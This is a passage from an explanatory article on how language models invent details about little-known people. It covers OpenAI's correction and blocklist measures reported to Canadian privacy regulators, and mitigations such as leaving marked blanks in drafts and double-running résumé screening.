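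Search helps least with people who have little written about them, because few pages, if any, state the missing fact. A search for Marsh finds no page that gives her degree, so the model must still abstain or guess.

OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that ChatGPT is unlikely to give out personal information about private individuals, because they seldom appear in its training data. That may well protect real information about Marsh, but it doesn't prevent invented details, since a model is most likely to be wrong about facts that seldom appear in its training data.

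The company has also introduced a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training text. The Canadian regulators expect it to reduce the risk of ChatGPT revealing private information. Its effect on how often ChatGPT invents details is less clear. A model trained on filtered text would learn even fewer facts about people like Marsh, so it could invent more about them unless it also declined to answer more often.

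### Corrections after the fact

Someone who discovers a false detail can ask the developer to correct it. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot yet make a model unlearn a particular fact. If OpenAI cannot correct an error, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist, which stops them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. For public figures, it can now block a single detail without blocking the rest. It can also prompt the model to search the web whenever a user asks about someone who has requested a correction.

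These methods work only if OpenAI can verify that the information is about the person who complained. The regulators identified this as a gap, particularly for people with common names. Blocking the name Helen Marsh would affect every woman who has it. Prompting a search would help the engineer only if her degree was online. She could add it to her staff page, but then she would have to publish more about herself to stop a company's product from inventing a degree for her.

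A correction also reaches only one developer. It does not change the conference programme that already lists Stanford, or the answers of other companies' models. The regulators published no figures on how often corrections succeed.

### Leaving blanks in drafts

For letters, résumés and introductions, the user can often prevent invented details by supplying the facts and telling the model to leave a marked blank for anything missing. Marsh's colleague could provide her job title and the subjects of her two talks, and ask for "[degree]" wherever the text needs her education. A blank is easier to notice in the draft than a plausible but invented university.

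When Armstrong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write résumés for an anonymous applicant, it left blanks in most of them without being told to. This does not show how reliably a model would leave blanks if asked. *Bias in the Tails* provides some support for restricting a model to supplied facts. Its prompt prohibited unsupported qualifications, and an automated check found that the résumés supported most of the factual sentences in the output well. But the researchers did not run the same task without the restriction, so the size of its effect is unknown.

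Employers who process thousands of applications cannot check every sentence. *Bias in the Tails* suggests running the model twice on the same résumé and having a person review the cases where the output differs most. This would flag roughly a fifth of all cases, including at least about three-quarters of those in which the name had an unusually large effect. It would work less well for invented degrees, because a model with a strong default could write "Stanford" both times. To catch these, the employer needs to compare the summary with the original résumé or ask the applicant.
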